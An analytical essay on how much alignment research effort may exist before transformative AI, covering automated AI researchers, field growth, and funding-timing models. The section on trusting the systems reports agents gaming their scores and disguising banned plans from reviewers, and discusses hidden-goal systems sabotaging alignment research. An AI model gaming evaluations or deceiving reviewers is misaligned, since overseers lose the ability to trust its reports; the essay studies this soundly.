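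Resolution, the new organisation with Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, has the most detailed plan outside the AI companies. In its launch post, Resolution argues that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that the companies' experimental methods are unlikely to give anyone confidence in advance that it will be safe. Since late 2025, AI systems have become good enough at coding to run experiments, and they have begun to make progress in mathematics, recently disproving one of Paul Erdős's geometry conjectures.

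The organisation calls its approach "semiautomated alignment theory". People judge which definitions, theorems and experiments are worth pursuing, while AI systems do much of the mathematics and run the tests. Resolution thinks theory is easier to automate safely than experiments aimed at raising a score, because researchers can both check a proof and test the prediction that follows from it. Having two ways to catch bad work lets each person supervise more AI work at once.

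Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch. It expects most of its impact to come from automation but is not confident that automation will work in time. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, have also criticized this approach as co-writers of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best test so far of AI systems as alignment researchers comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known failures, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

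Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It kept trying for up to 48 hours, and the agents could build on one another's results. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

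For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for the same benchmarks. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

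Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the agents could test and improve their ideas and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it is partly due to luck. The researchers' inability to test their ideas is probably the more important reason. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who could have run even one experiment would have noticed this and changed the method.

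The result is still impressive for its cost. Each agent uses about $4 of AI computing an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours costs around $960, plus the chips for training. Eight hours of human work on a single idea cost up to $1,200.

The check on general abilities was fairly weak. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods for those five passed because the test was too small to catch drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The paper's narrower title fits the evidence better than the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

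In a smaller trial, closer to how a company might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the 65% probably overstates how close its version came to the released model in general.

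Other work from 2026 reports similar results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Anthropic also reports that its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In all these studies, the agents had a score they could use to measure their progress.

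### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no such score, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. An agent had six days, $3,000 of AI computing and additional chips to answer each paper's central question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One question, from staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model is working on data unlike its training data.

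The agents handled all the engineering without human help, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent, although they could see how much was left.

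AI reviewers found many of the problems the authors later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

This evidence comes from two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. They had also already answered the questions in their own way. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did so well in Anthropic's main experiment, so the difference in results probably comes from the type of task. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5, which would show whether the gap is closing.

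### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The evidence is OpenAI's own measurement that, by mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The ratio had been below one until June.

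These figures count how long agents run, not how much useful work they do in eight hours, so they don't mean OpenAI has quadrupled its research workforce. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Longer tasks needed more steering, and researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. The agents' success rates rose between January and July, but an AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

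If an average OpenAI researcher directs about three agents and steps in regularly, AI labour still depends heavily on how many people can direct it. For a surge to far exceed all previous human work, each person would have to supervise hundreds of agents, or the agents would have to work unsupervised.

### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

The amount of AI labour in the last months before transformative AI arrives also depends on how fast AI systems improve the next generation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if people added no more staff or computing power.

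One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Historically, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. By the analysis's estimate, a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points have to make AI useful enough to triple research effort again without more people or chips, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

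Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has raised engineering productivity by 9% in recent years. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineering productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average is probably lower still. But the average covers more than a year, and they think the effect of each point is rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

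A shortage of chips could slow it down, because copying an AI researcher doesn't copy the chips that its experiments run on. AI systems may also speed up only tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making software run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration in these tasks before acceleration in broader abilities. Alignment research would then get plenty of help with known, measurable failures and much less with the open questions that the agents failed on in the NeurIPS test.

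Alignment labour could surge even if AI progress isn't self-sustaining, because existing systems could do a lot of useful work if developers gave them enough computing power. Self-sustaining progress would make the surge larger but leave less time to use it. Cunningham and colleagues list less time for safeguards among the dangers of such progress.

### Adding to human work or multiplying it

The value of human research done now depends on how AI labour combines with it. A 2025 forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, sets out two possibilities. In the additive model, humans do some of the work needed to solve alignment and AI systems do the rest, so only the total matters. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems contribute 90,000 researcher-years:

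- If humans have done 10,000 researcher-years, the total is 10,000 + 90,000 = 100,000.
- If humans have done 20,000, the total is 20,000 + 90,000 = 110,000, only 10% more.

In the multiplicative model, human experts direct and judge the work of AI systems, and the better they understand the problem, the more useful work they get out of them. Suppose AI makes each researcher-year of human understanding worth ten:

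- If humans have done 10,000 researcher-years, the result is 10,000 × 10 = 100,000.
- If humans have done 20,000, the result is 20,000 × 10 = 200,000, twice as much.

Doubling the early human work adds a tenth to the total under the additive model and doubles it under the multiplicative model. If the additive model is right, today's growth rate hardly matters, and people should concentrate on making sure somebody can use AI labour safely when it arrives. If the multiplicative model is right, slow growth now would also reduce the later surge in effort from AI.

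One commenter on the post agreed that people will have to direct the AI systems but doubted that expertise would be the limit for long. The commenter thought better tools for monitoring AI and checking its work would help more, because they would let developers use more powerful systems at the same risk of catastrophe, and this would help with every alignment problem. The original poster objected that nobody can measure that risk well enough to hold it constant, and that learning to measure it requires the fundamental research the tools are supposed to replace. Another reader had found language models useful only for questions the reader could almost answer already, which fits the multiplicative model.

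Chen and colleagues' experiment supports parts of both. In 30 runs the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which fits the additive model, since human guidance made little difference. But the agents still relied on earlier human work. People had chosen the failures and built the benchmarks, and when the agents didn't begin with a review of past research, they closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29%, although this compares only one run of each kind.

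The NeurIPS test is closer to the multiplicative model. The original researchers could see why the agents' conclusions didn't follow because they had spent months on the same questions. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and limit progress.

The additive model is therefore probably a reasonable approximation for failures that researchers can already measure, while the multiplicative model is probably better for questions where someone has to judge what a result means. If solving alignment mostly requires that kind of judgment, today's researchers matter much more than their share of the total labour suggests.

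Another reply to the post proposed that, before AI labour becomes abundant, people should focus on whatever is needed to use it safely, on work that AI will struggle to speed up, such as conceptual research and policy, and on problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones AI can handle.

### Checking research that has no clear test

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI systems could produce a great deal of research that looks convincing and is wrong, even if they were not trying to deceive anyone. Some important tasks in alignment have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a test on a weak, safe model shows about a powerful, dangerous one. Another is combining evidence from many studies. Fifty reassuring studies are much weaker evidence than they seem if they all depend on the same mistaken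 assumption.

Human researchers make such errors too, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives several reasons why AI systems' errors would be harder to catch. Developers train the systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones people miss. AI systems also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might put "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. AI systems may also produce too much research for anyone to see how the results depend on each other.

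Other sciences have eventually corrected such errors through experiments, as physics did with the belief that light travels through an invisible ether. In alignment, a company might deploy a misaligned system because of a wrong assessment, and the mistake could cause a catastrophe before anyone found it.

If this is right, the formula for the completion probability can't count AI researcher-years at full value. A hundred thousand of them could bring the field no closer to the required effort while leading everyone to believe that it had finished.

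The paper considers the two main responses unproven. One is for developers to train AI systems on tasks that people can check and hope that good research habits carry over to the rest. The other is to break hard questions into parts that people can judge, or to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Resolution's answer is to test theory and experiment against each other, but it admits that its theories will simplify real systems, so even a formal proof will need an experimental check.

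AI reviewers may also help. In the NeurIPS test, they were better at finding flaws than the agents were at fixing them, and Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. But they had only bad papers to test the reviewers on, so they can't tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Trusting the systems that do the work

The objection about checking assumes the AI systems are honest. A system with hidden goals could deliberately do poor alignment research, or help build a successor that shares those goals. Under the usual plan, each generation of AI provides the evidence that the next one is safe, so a misaligned system early in the chain could compromise every later generation. Resolution concedes that AI systems might become misaligned before they are good enough to automate the research.

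Chen and colleagues found that current agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating affected the reported results. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined system might have been much harder to catch. Automated research would also rely on teams of agents, and Anthropic has found that teams produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

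Defenders of the plan reply that it can start with systems too weak to deceive their developers, and that each generation only has to align one slightly more capable than itself. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is an early example, since the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch index. But Anthropic's main experiment used Claude models to do the research, approve the code and judge the final audits. If Claude had a flaw it couldn't detect, none of these steps would have caught it. Using models from different developers would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

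### How much of the labour goes to alignment

AI systems that can do alignment research can also do capabilities research, and are probably better at it. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, train a model, and try again. Some alignment failures might appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so each test for them would take days. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that automated alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities.

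Faster capabilities research also brings the arrival date forward. If transformative AI would arrive in ten years at today's pace, but AI labour makes capabilities research five times as fast, it would arrive in two years. A field of 600 people would then have to produce five times as much each year to do the same total amount of research before it arrives. At a crowding exponent of 0.5, this would take 25 times as much labour, or 15,000 people. The company in Cotra's example, which has AI labour equal to 100,000 people but uses 0.1% of it for safety, would have to raise that share to about 14%.

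Companies are unlikely to reach such a share without planning to. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. This is only one week of data on one type of training, but it suggests that limiting dangerous work frees computing power mainly for other model development unless someone sets it aside for alignment. OpenAI's attempt to reserve 20% of its computing power for its Superalignment team failed within a year.

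Outside organisations can buy AI labour and use all of it for alignment, as Resolution intends to. However, Resolution's research into automating alignment could also make AI systems better at everything else, a concern the members of its new agent foundations team raise in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Their best guess is that Resolution will concentrate on getting the most out of existing models and avoid research that might improve general capabilities.

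## How much the completion probability depends on the trajectory

The total alignment work done before transformative AI arrives would differ greatly between continued growth, a plateau, a late surge and abundant AI labour. How much this changes the completion probability depends on how much time is left and how much work alignment needs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a forecast. It starts in September 2025 with the 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count and 3,000 researcher-years of work already done. The 3,000 is rounded from about 3,150, which is what a field that had always grown at 21% a year would have accumulated by the time it reached 600 people (600 divided by the natural logarithm of 1.21).

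Required effort is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 3,000 and 3,000,000 researcher-years. If E is the cumulative effort at arrival, the completion probability is log(E / 3,000) / log(1,000), and every doubling of E adds ten percentage points. The crowding exponent is 1 to begin with, so each new researcher is as productive as the existing ones. Effort follows one of four trajectories:

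- **Growth:** headcount rises by 21% a year until arrival.
- **Flat:** headcount stays at 600.
- **Surge:** headcount stays at 600 until two years before arrival, then jumps to 6,000.
- **AI labour:** headcount stays at 600 until one year before arrival, when AI systems raise the total to the equivalent of 60,000 people.

| Trajectory | Arrival after 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Average |
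|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 9% | 14% | 28% | 56% | 27% |
| Flat | 7% | 10% | 16% | 23% | 14% |
| Surge | 24% | 25% | 27% | 31% | 27% |
| AI labour | 44% | 45% | 45% | 46% | 45% |

Take growth with arrival after ten years. The field reaches about 4,000 people and adds roughly 18,000 researcher-years, which brings the total to 21,000. That is seven times the starting figure, and log 7 / log 1,000 is 28%. (These sums treat growth as continuous, which gives slightly higher totals than adding up whole years.)

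If arrival is three years away, continued growth in the field adds only two points to the completion probability, compared with the flat case in which growth stops today. A tenfold surge adds 17 points and AI labour adds 37. If arrival is 20 years away, growth adds 33 points and the surge adds only eight. Growth overtakes the surge when arrival is a little under ten years away, and it overtakes AI labour at about 16 and a half years.

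The exact growth rate also matters more the later transformative AI arrives. If it arrives after three years, the lowest and highest rates that fit McAleese's data, 15% and 30% a year, give completion probabilities of 8% and 9%. If it arrives after 20 years, they give 45% and 72%. Better headcounts would therefore help someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 a lot, but would barely help someone who expects it in 2028.

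The average completion probability is 27% under both growth and the surge. More than half of the growth average comes from the 20-year case, while the probability under the surge is about the same at every arrival date. For someone who thinks arrival in three years and arrival in five are equally likely, and rules out anything later, the average is 11% under growth and 24% under the surge.

The equal weights on the four dates are arbitrary, but a more realistic forecast changes the averages little. Ord gives weights to successive US presidential terms and the years after them, which roughly match the four dates. Applying his weights to the dates in order gives averages of 24% for growth, 13% for flat effort, 26% for the surge and 45% for AI labour.

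If the field grows by 21% a year and then has ten times as many people in the last two years as it otherwise would, the completion probability is 28%, 34%, 48% and 75% for the four dates. The average is 46%, about the same as for AI labour on top of a flat field.

### Where the order-of-magnitude assumption comes from

These results depend heavily on the even spread over orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt derived this spread in two steps in his essay on problems of unknown difficulty. He started with someone who knows nothing about how hard a problem is. That person has no reason to favour any scale, so their beliefs have to look the same whether they measure effort in hours or centuries. Only a power law has this property. He then supposed that people have spent z units of effort without success, which turns the beliefs into a Pareto distribution. The chance that the next unit solves the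 problem is then α/z, where α sets how quickly the probability falls at higher difficulties.

The second step allows for people who know a little. Their real beliefs would form a smooth, broad curve that nobody could write down exactly, so he approximated it with a uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale. He admitted that this is crude, but in his example it was never off by much more than a factor of two in the middle of the range, and people find it easier to guess the highest plausible difficulty than to guess α.

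He also described cases where the box fails. If a problem contains a routine part that is certain to take 1,000 units of effort, the difficulty can't be less than 1,000, and much of the probability may be just above that. If there is a slow but sure method that takes 100,000 units, the distribution has a spike at that point. Alignment could plausibly have a minimum difficulty, as in the first case, if any solution has to include a long programme of testing on each new generation of systems. That minimum would lower the completion probability most if transformative AI arrives early.

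A Pareto distribution also always leaves some chance of success in the next minute, even though people may know that they are not close. For example, nobody expects an extra $100 to produce a working fusion reactor today. Cotton-Barratt thought this mattered little for deciding whether to add resources, but it matters more for reading the table above, where flat effort for three years has a 7% chance of solving alignment. Many researchers would call that too high.

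### The same example under other assumptions

The next table repeats the average over the four dates with one or two assumptions changed each time.

| Assumption | Growth | Flat | Surge | AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 27% | 14% | 27% | 45% |
| Past effort of 10,000 researcher-years | 16% | 6% | 14% | 29% |
| Pareto distribution for required effort | 22% | 13% | 23% | 36% |
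| Crowding exponent of 0.5 | 19% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Required effort between 10,000 and 100,000 | 33% | 4% | 28% | 83% |
| Required effort between 10,000 and 100,000, crowding exponent of 0.5 | 18% | 4% | 8% | 13% |

The second row uses the midpoint in *How hard a problem is alignment?* for the work already done, and raises the range of required effort to match (10,000 to 10,000,000). All the probabilities fall, because 600 people add only 6% a year to the total instead of 20%. The trajectories stay in roughly the same order.

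The Pareto row uses α = 0.145, which gives the first extra researcher-year the same chance of success as in the original example. Each probability p then becomes 1 − e^(−p), which barely changes small probabilities and lowers large ones.

The crowding exponent matters much more, mostly when effort increases suddenly. At 0.5, even a hundredfold increase in people gives only ten times the output. If arrival is three years away, the completion probability drops from 44% to 18% on the AI labour trajectory, but only from 9% to 8% on the growth trajectory. If arrival is 20 years away, the growth trajectory's probability also drops, from 56% to 37%. It is unclear whether 0.5 is the right exponent for AI labour, and developers may never devote as much AI labour to alignment as the trajectory assumes.

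*beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that for all-or-nothing problems such as alignment, extra effort is worth more when the range of possible difficulties is narrower. If the range spans one order of magnitude instead of three, doubling total effort adds 30 percentage points to the completion probability instead of ten, as long as the total stays inside the range.

| Required effort 10,000–100,000 | Arrival after 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
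|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0% | 0% | 32% | 100% |
| Flat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Surge | 19% | 23% | 30% | 41% |
| AI labour | 81% | 82% | 84% | 87% |

Here the completion probability depends almost entirely on the trajectory. After five years of growth, the field has done 8,000 researcher-years of work, which is less than the easiest possible version of the problem requires, while after 20 years it has done more than the hardest version requires.

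With an even narrower range of required effort, the choice of trajectory can move the completion probability from 0 to 100%. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the work is 10–20% done. If the field has put in 3,000 researcher-years so far, the total required is 15,000 to 30,000. Flat effort then has no chance of finishing by any of the four dates, while AI labour is certain to finish by all of them. If past effort is instead 10,000 researcher-years, as the essay estimates, flat effort still has no chance, but AI labour has only a 51% to 70% chance.

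People who feel sure how hard alignment is should therefore care most about which forecast of effort is right. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that this confidence is often misplaced. If someone's best guess of the difficulty is just above what the field will achieve without extra effort, that effort can look certain to make the difference. Under realistic uncertainty, it raises the probability of success by only a few percentage points. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that a small improvement in the odds still justifies the work.

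### Cook and Corlouer's model

The worked example takes each trajectory as given. Cook and Corlouer ask which trajectory would be best for a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. The funder can spend on research or on influence, meaning the ability to get AI developers to use the research. Unspent money earns a return.

Each kind of spending builds up a stock. For research, the yearly change is:

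change in R = x^0.3 × R^α − 0.03 × R

Here x is the year's research spending and R is the stock of research, 3% of which goes out of date each year. The exponent α determines whether earlier research makes new research easier or harder. At the default of 0, earlier research does neither. Influence follows a similar equation but has lower returns and decays much faster, with half of it gone in under three years. It also gets more expensive as other groups try to influence the same companies.

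The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, in which more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives in a given year is 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))), where l sets the steepness of the curve and S₀ its midpoint. In the medium-difficulty case, the chance of success would have been 10% if AGI had arrived in 2022.

The funder wants the spending path that gives the highest average chance of success over all possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes. This is an optimal control problem, because money spent this year can't earn interest and buy more research later. Cook and Corlouer solve it numerically. The method doesn't always find the best path, and the user has to choose about 40 inputs.

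The result that bears most directly on the size of the field is the effect of the funder's starting money. With the assumed $4 billion, the discounted chance of success is 0.317.

| Starting money | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.044 |
| One tenth | 0.092 |
| Half | 0.219 |
| Base ($4 billion) | 0.317 |
| One and a half times | 0.386 |
| Ten times | 0.668 |

Halving the money cuts the chance of success by almost a third, and a tenfold increase roughly doubles it. Between half and ten times the base amount, each doubling adds about ten percentage points. Doubling effort in the worked example adds a similar amount, but this is a coincidence because that example doubles work, not money. Below a tenth of the base amount, extra money barely raises the chance of success because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat there. The even spread over orders of magnitude has no such flat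 stretch.

The row for half the money became the relevant one when FTX went bankrupt, 18 days after Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022. They had counted the $17 billion fortune of FTX's co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as more than half of the wealth behind effective altruism.

The timing of spending also matters, though usually less than the amount. The comparison path spends 2% of the money on research and 2% on influence every year. At medium difficulty, the best path found improves on it by 39% if the median arrival date is 2030, 15% if it is 2040 and 12% if it is 2050. When alignment is hard and arrival is likely to be late, the gain is under 2%.

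The best path spends 25–35% of the money each year until 2030 with a 2030 median, and roughly 5–15% a year with a 2050 median. These rates depend on point estimates for all 40 inputs. When Cook later gave most of the inputs a range instead, the best fixed rate was only 4–6% a year.

They also tested slower growth in the funder's capital. Their standard case has capital growing by 20% a year, slowing towards 8.5% over ten years. In two pessimistic cases it grows by 10% slowing to 5%, or by 5% throughout. The best spending rate falls in both, though it stays above the capital's growth rate and above what funders were spending at the time. They don't report the chance of success for either case. Judging from the table of starting money, slow growth that left funders with half as much to spend might reduce the chance of success by something like a third.

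### The fire alarm in Cook and Corlouer's model

The model represents a late surge as a "fire alarm". In the short version, funders spend 10% of their money in the last six months, and the chance of success rises by 36%. In the long version, they spend 20% over a year, and it rises by 56%. Both gains are larger than the 22% gain from starting with 50% more money.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, an alarm raises the best spending rate before it happens as well as after, so it isn't a reason to save money beforehand. They also assume that research done before the alarm makes later research more productive, so that doubling the stock of earlier research raises later output by 23%. This is a mild form of the multiplicative view of AI labour.

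Their assumptions about late spending are very pessimistic. They expect panic, secrecy inside the leading companies, and only a handful of people with the access to do useful work, so they set the exponent on research spending after the alarm at 0.05. Doubling that spending raises research output by 3.5%. The exponent for influence is 0.1.

The sizes of the two gains are unreliable because of an error in the model that an early reader pointed out. The model uses one exponent before the alarm and another after it, so the comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money. For research spending of 100 million dollars a year, counting in millions makes a year of early work look about three times as productive as a year of late work, while counting in dollars makes it look 100 times as productive. The main results assume no alarm, so the error doesn't affect them.

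### Research by everyone else

Cook and Corlouer consider their model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out outside research. This does no harm if other people do little research. If they do a lot, the outcome depends on them, and one funder's schedule barely matters. Cook and Corlouer suggest that funders may do the most good by getting others to do a lot of research, but the model can't represent that.

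Suppose research outside the funder's control grew by 21% a year, or tenfold in the last two years. The stock of research would then rise along the curve even if the funder spent nothing, and an extra dollar would be worth more if the total was near the steep middle and less if it was beyond it. They propose adding a term for outside research to the equation for R but don't add one.

A simpler version of their model is closer to a model of people than of money. The funder, or the community as a whole, has a stock of capacity that includes skills, trust and staff. It can let the stock grow by 20–40% a year or "crunch", using it up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. With median arrival in 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses at most about 3% of capacity a year on such work for a long time, and the heaviest crunching starts after the single most likely arrival date. Under that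 plan, the funder or community would be badly prepared if AGI came early.

The best strategy is to spend quickly in the main model but to build in the simpler one, a large disagreement between two models by the same people. Most of what money buys in the main model lasts, whereas 63% of the direct work in the simpler one is worthless a year later. The right trajectory therefore depends on whether today's alignment research will still be useful when transformative AI arrives.

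Planning for the wrong arrival date can lower the chance of success. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compared a funder who expects AGI around 2027 with one who expects it around 2039. If a funder was almost sure of the later date but learned that the earlier one was right, switching to the best spending schedule for it would raise the chance of success by about 40%. Correcting the opposite mistake would raise it by about 20%. Shifting less than ten percentage points of probability from one date to the other made almost no difference.

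### Dickens's two models

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, by the independent researcher Michael Dickens (2021), uses a simpler model. Donors start with a fixed amount of capital and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. The required spending and the date of AGI both follow log-normal distributions. If donors have bought enough research when AGI arrives, they can use whatever money is left, and otherwise everyone dies.

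With a median arrival date of 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median 100 years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. With a median ten years away, it is to spend 5% a year for the first decade, the highest rate in any of the cases.

These rates are far below Cook and Corlouer's 25–35% for a 2030 median. One reason is that Dickens values money left over after AGI, while Cook and Corlouer do not. In an earlier draft, where leftover money was worthless, his plan also spent much faster and in some conditions used up the whole budget. In both models, funders should still spend faster when arrival is closer.

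Dickens assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research immediately. When a reader asked what would happen if people were the scarce resource instead, he quickly adapted the model. He supposed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that effort spent on recruitment returned 20% a year, and that the median arrival date was 2050. The best plan was to only recruit until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

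At 20% growth a year, 1% of the required labour becomes the full amount in about 25 years, so research done much earlier would have been too small to matter. Following the plan means giving up on roughly half of possible futures, those in which AGI arrives before 2050. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled the labour correctly, because people who do research today can also work next year.

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, leaves out research and only tries to spread his donations evenly over the years until a technological singularity, whose date is uncertain. If it were equally likely to come in five years or ten, he would give 15% of his starting money in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a median timeline of seven years, he would give about 20% in the first year in his model, and less each year after that.

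Dickens's model doesn't include research, so it can't show how much the chance of success depends on timing. But he is deciding how to donate his own money, and his median is now seven years away, so his case shows how an individual's plan shifts toward giving earlier as the expected date gets closer. One commenter also argued for donating early because other people's donations would rise as AI became more important and donors got richer.

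### What a researcher-year is worth now

Cotton-Barratt made that argument about the whole field in 2015. If AI arrives soon, only the people working today can help. If it arrives in 50 years, many others will have worked on the problem by then, so one more year of work today adds little to the total.

His first model favored early scenarios by about three to one, which is the product of three median answers from his colleagues. They thought that AI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the 50 years after that, and that work aimed at early arrival was 1.5 times as relevant because people can see what it will need. They also thought that later scenarios would have ten times as much total work. The answers varied so much that swapping one person's for another's could reverse the conclusion.

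The first answer has since changed the most. The early period in Ord's report ends in 2035, and he now gives 76% to arrival by January 2037, so the ratio of early to late is more than three to one, up from about one to five. If the other 2015 answers still held, which is doubtful, even the model that favoured late scenarios would now favour early ones by about nine to one.

In the worked example, the value of extra work depends on the trajectory. The table shows how many percentage points the completion probability would rise if the field did 600 more researcher-years of work right now, equal to one year of its current effort.

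| Trajectory | Arrival after 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, unaffected by the extra work | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Flat | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Surge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| AI labour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Growth, with the extra work feeding it | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The extra work matters most if no more researchers join the field, and about nine times less on average if AI systems will increase research effort a hundredfold at the end. Someone who expects abundant AI labour has little reason to do ordinary research now, unless it makes that labour more useful.

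The last row follows Cotton-Barratt's second model. He assumed that a field that has done 1% more work stays 1% ahead forever, because the extra work draws in more people. If 600 researcher-years put the field 20% ahead, they add the same 2.6 points whether AI arrives in three years or 20. But extra research would take time to attract people, so the three-year figure is too high, and a field that levels off would lose its lead.

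Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, updates the comparison using scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Early scenarios have fewer people working on them and a higher risk to reduce. Later ones allow more time for funding and the number of people to grow, and the note estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year in the past. But governments and other donors would also have had longer to act, so the best opportunities might already be taken.

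Forethought concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most effect if AI research is fully automated within two to ten years. People who can do the research should focus on the early end of that range, and funders on the later end, because funders need time to find projects that can absorb large sums. Forethought also expects the transition to be slower if it comes later, which could give funders time to pay for AIs to do research at a scale they could never reach by hiring people.

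### Models that count time instead of people

Some models leave out the number of researchers. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, the risk falls by a fixed amount for each year that AI takes to arrive, so it is 44% if AI arrives in 2028 and 27% if it arrives in 2045. A tenfold increase in researchers would not change those numbers unless it changed the yearly rate.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of two countries racing to build AGI, models the chance of a safe AGI as rising with research time at a diminishing rate, from near zero toward certainty. The speed of learning is a fixed parameter, as if the size of the research team never changed. The model therefore treats a delay as equally useful whether 600 or 60,000 people work on safety during it.

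*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a hazard that builds up over time. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. Safety research lowers the hazard gradually, so a field that finished most of the work would have removed much of the danger, and the completion probability would be a poor summary. But nobody has measured how much hazard a month of research removes, so hazard models have no better evidence for their central number than threshold models have for theirs.

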